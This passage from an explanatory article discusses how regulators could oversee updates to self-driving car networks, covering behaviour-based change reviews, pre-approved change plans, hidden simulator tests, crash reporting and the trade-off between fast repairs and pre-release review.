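| Britain, planned for unsupervised driving | The government authorises the vehicle and a responsible company | Depends on the terms of the authorisation | Company reports and incident inspectors |
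| China | The authorities approve the vehicle | Filing, and approval for some changes | Incident reports and recalls |

### Matching the review to the size of the change

An authority could require a full review for large changes and a short one for small changes. This would save effort, but someone has to measure the size of each change. Counting changed parameters doesn't work, because retraining can alter nearly all of them while the car drives almost the same.

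Behaviour is a better measure. The authority could run the old and new networks on the same million simulated scenes. If they act differently in 2,000 of them, inspectors could check whether the new behaviour is better in those scenes. The old network should be the last version that had a full review, because otherwise a company could make a large change through a dozen small ones. The method would miss differences in situations that the scenes don't include, and two networks that agree in 99.8% of scenes may disagree mainly at railway crossings.

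Authorities can also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and the tests each must pass, and may then release updates within that plan without a new application. A plan for a driving network could allow retraining on new clips but not a higher maximum speed or a new kind of road. Such a plan would work only if its tests could detect regressions in behaviour that the company did not mean to change.

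Frequent reviews seem affordable, and are probably limited more by qualified staff and time than by money. RDW's disputed bill was €73,000 a month, or about €22 a year for each of the 40,000 Dutch cars.

### Raw data and hidden tests

An authority with access to raw recordings could check whether the company's summaries are right. But it could not watch millions of hours of video, and it would have only the clips that the company's triggers had saved. It would learn more from a random sample of driving and from triggers of its own. For example, it could have cars spend a month saving every approach to a railway crossing with flashing lights, successes as well as failures. It could then calculate the failure rate, which nobody outside Tesla can do now.

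Companies can reasonably object that recordings reveal trade secrets and their customers' movements. Inspectors could view the recordings on the company's premises, or receive clips with faces, number plates and exact locations removed. But removing faces can hide evidence, such as whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

Hidden tests need less data from the company. An independent laboratory could test each release on simulated scenes kept secret from the company's engineers, as a company can do for its own release decisions. Like the company, the laboratory would have to replace any scenes it disclosed to the engineers. It would also need a simulator that reproduces each car's cameras and matches real driving, which is difficult even for the companies to build.

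Track tests don't rely on a simulator, but they cover few situations, and a manufacturer can prepare for them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing customers' cars on roads they don't announce in advance.

### Agreed reporting and fast repairs

Regular reports are the cheapest option and the easiest to extend to every company. They should use common definitions and list crashes, serious takeovers and miles driven for each software version and road type. But they reveal a problem only after people have been exposed to it, and they rely on each company to find its own failures. Tesla's difficulty in identifying crashes in poor visibility shows why an authority also needs to check the records against police, insurance or hospital data.

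Reviewing updates before release delays repairs. Suppose a fault injures one person for every 20 million miles and the fleet drives that distance daily. A 60-day review of a working repair would then lead to 60 more injuries. This is the best argument for the American system, where a repair can reach every car within days. Waymo, for example, sent out its school bus update before it filed the recall.

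But the argument depends on the repair working and breaking nothing else. Violations continued after Waymo's update, and a retrained network may introduce a new fault that injures as many people as the old one. A review that caught the new fault would prevent one injury for each day the company would otherwise have taken to notice it.

Regulators could let a company restrict its system immediately and report the change afterwards, but require testing before it releases a retrained network. The company could lower the maximum speed, switch the system off in fog or route robotaxis away from a dangerous crossing. Restrictions have risks too, because a sudden handover can surprise a driver and a detour may use a worse road. But their effects are far easier to predict than those of new parameters, so the company can reduce the danger quickly without putting an untested network in every car.
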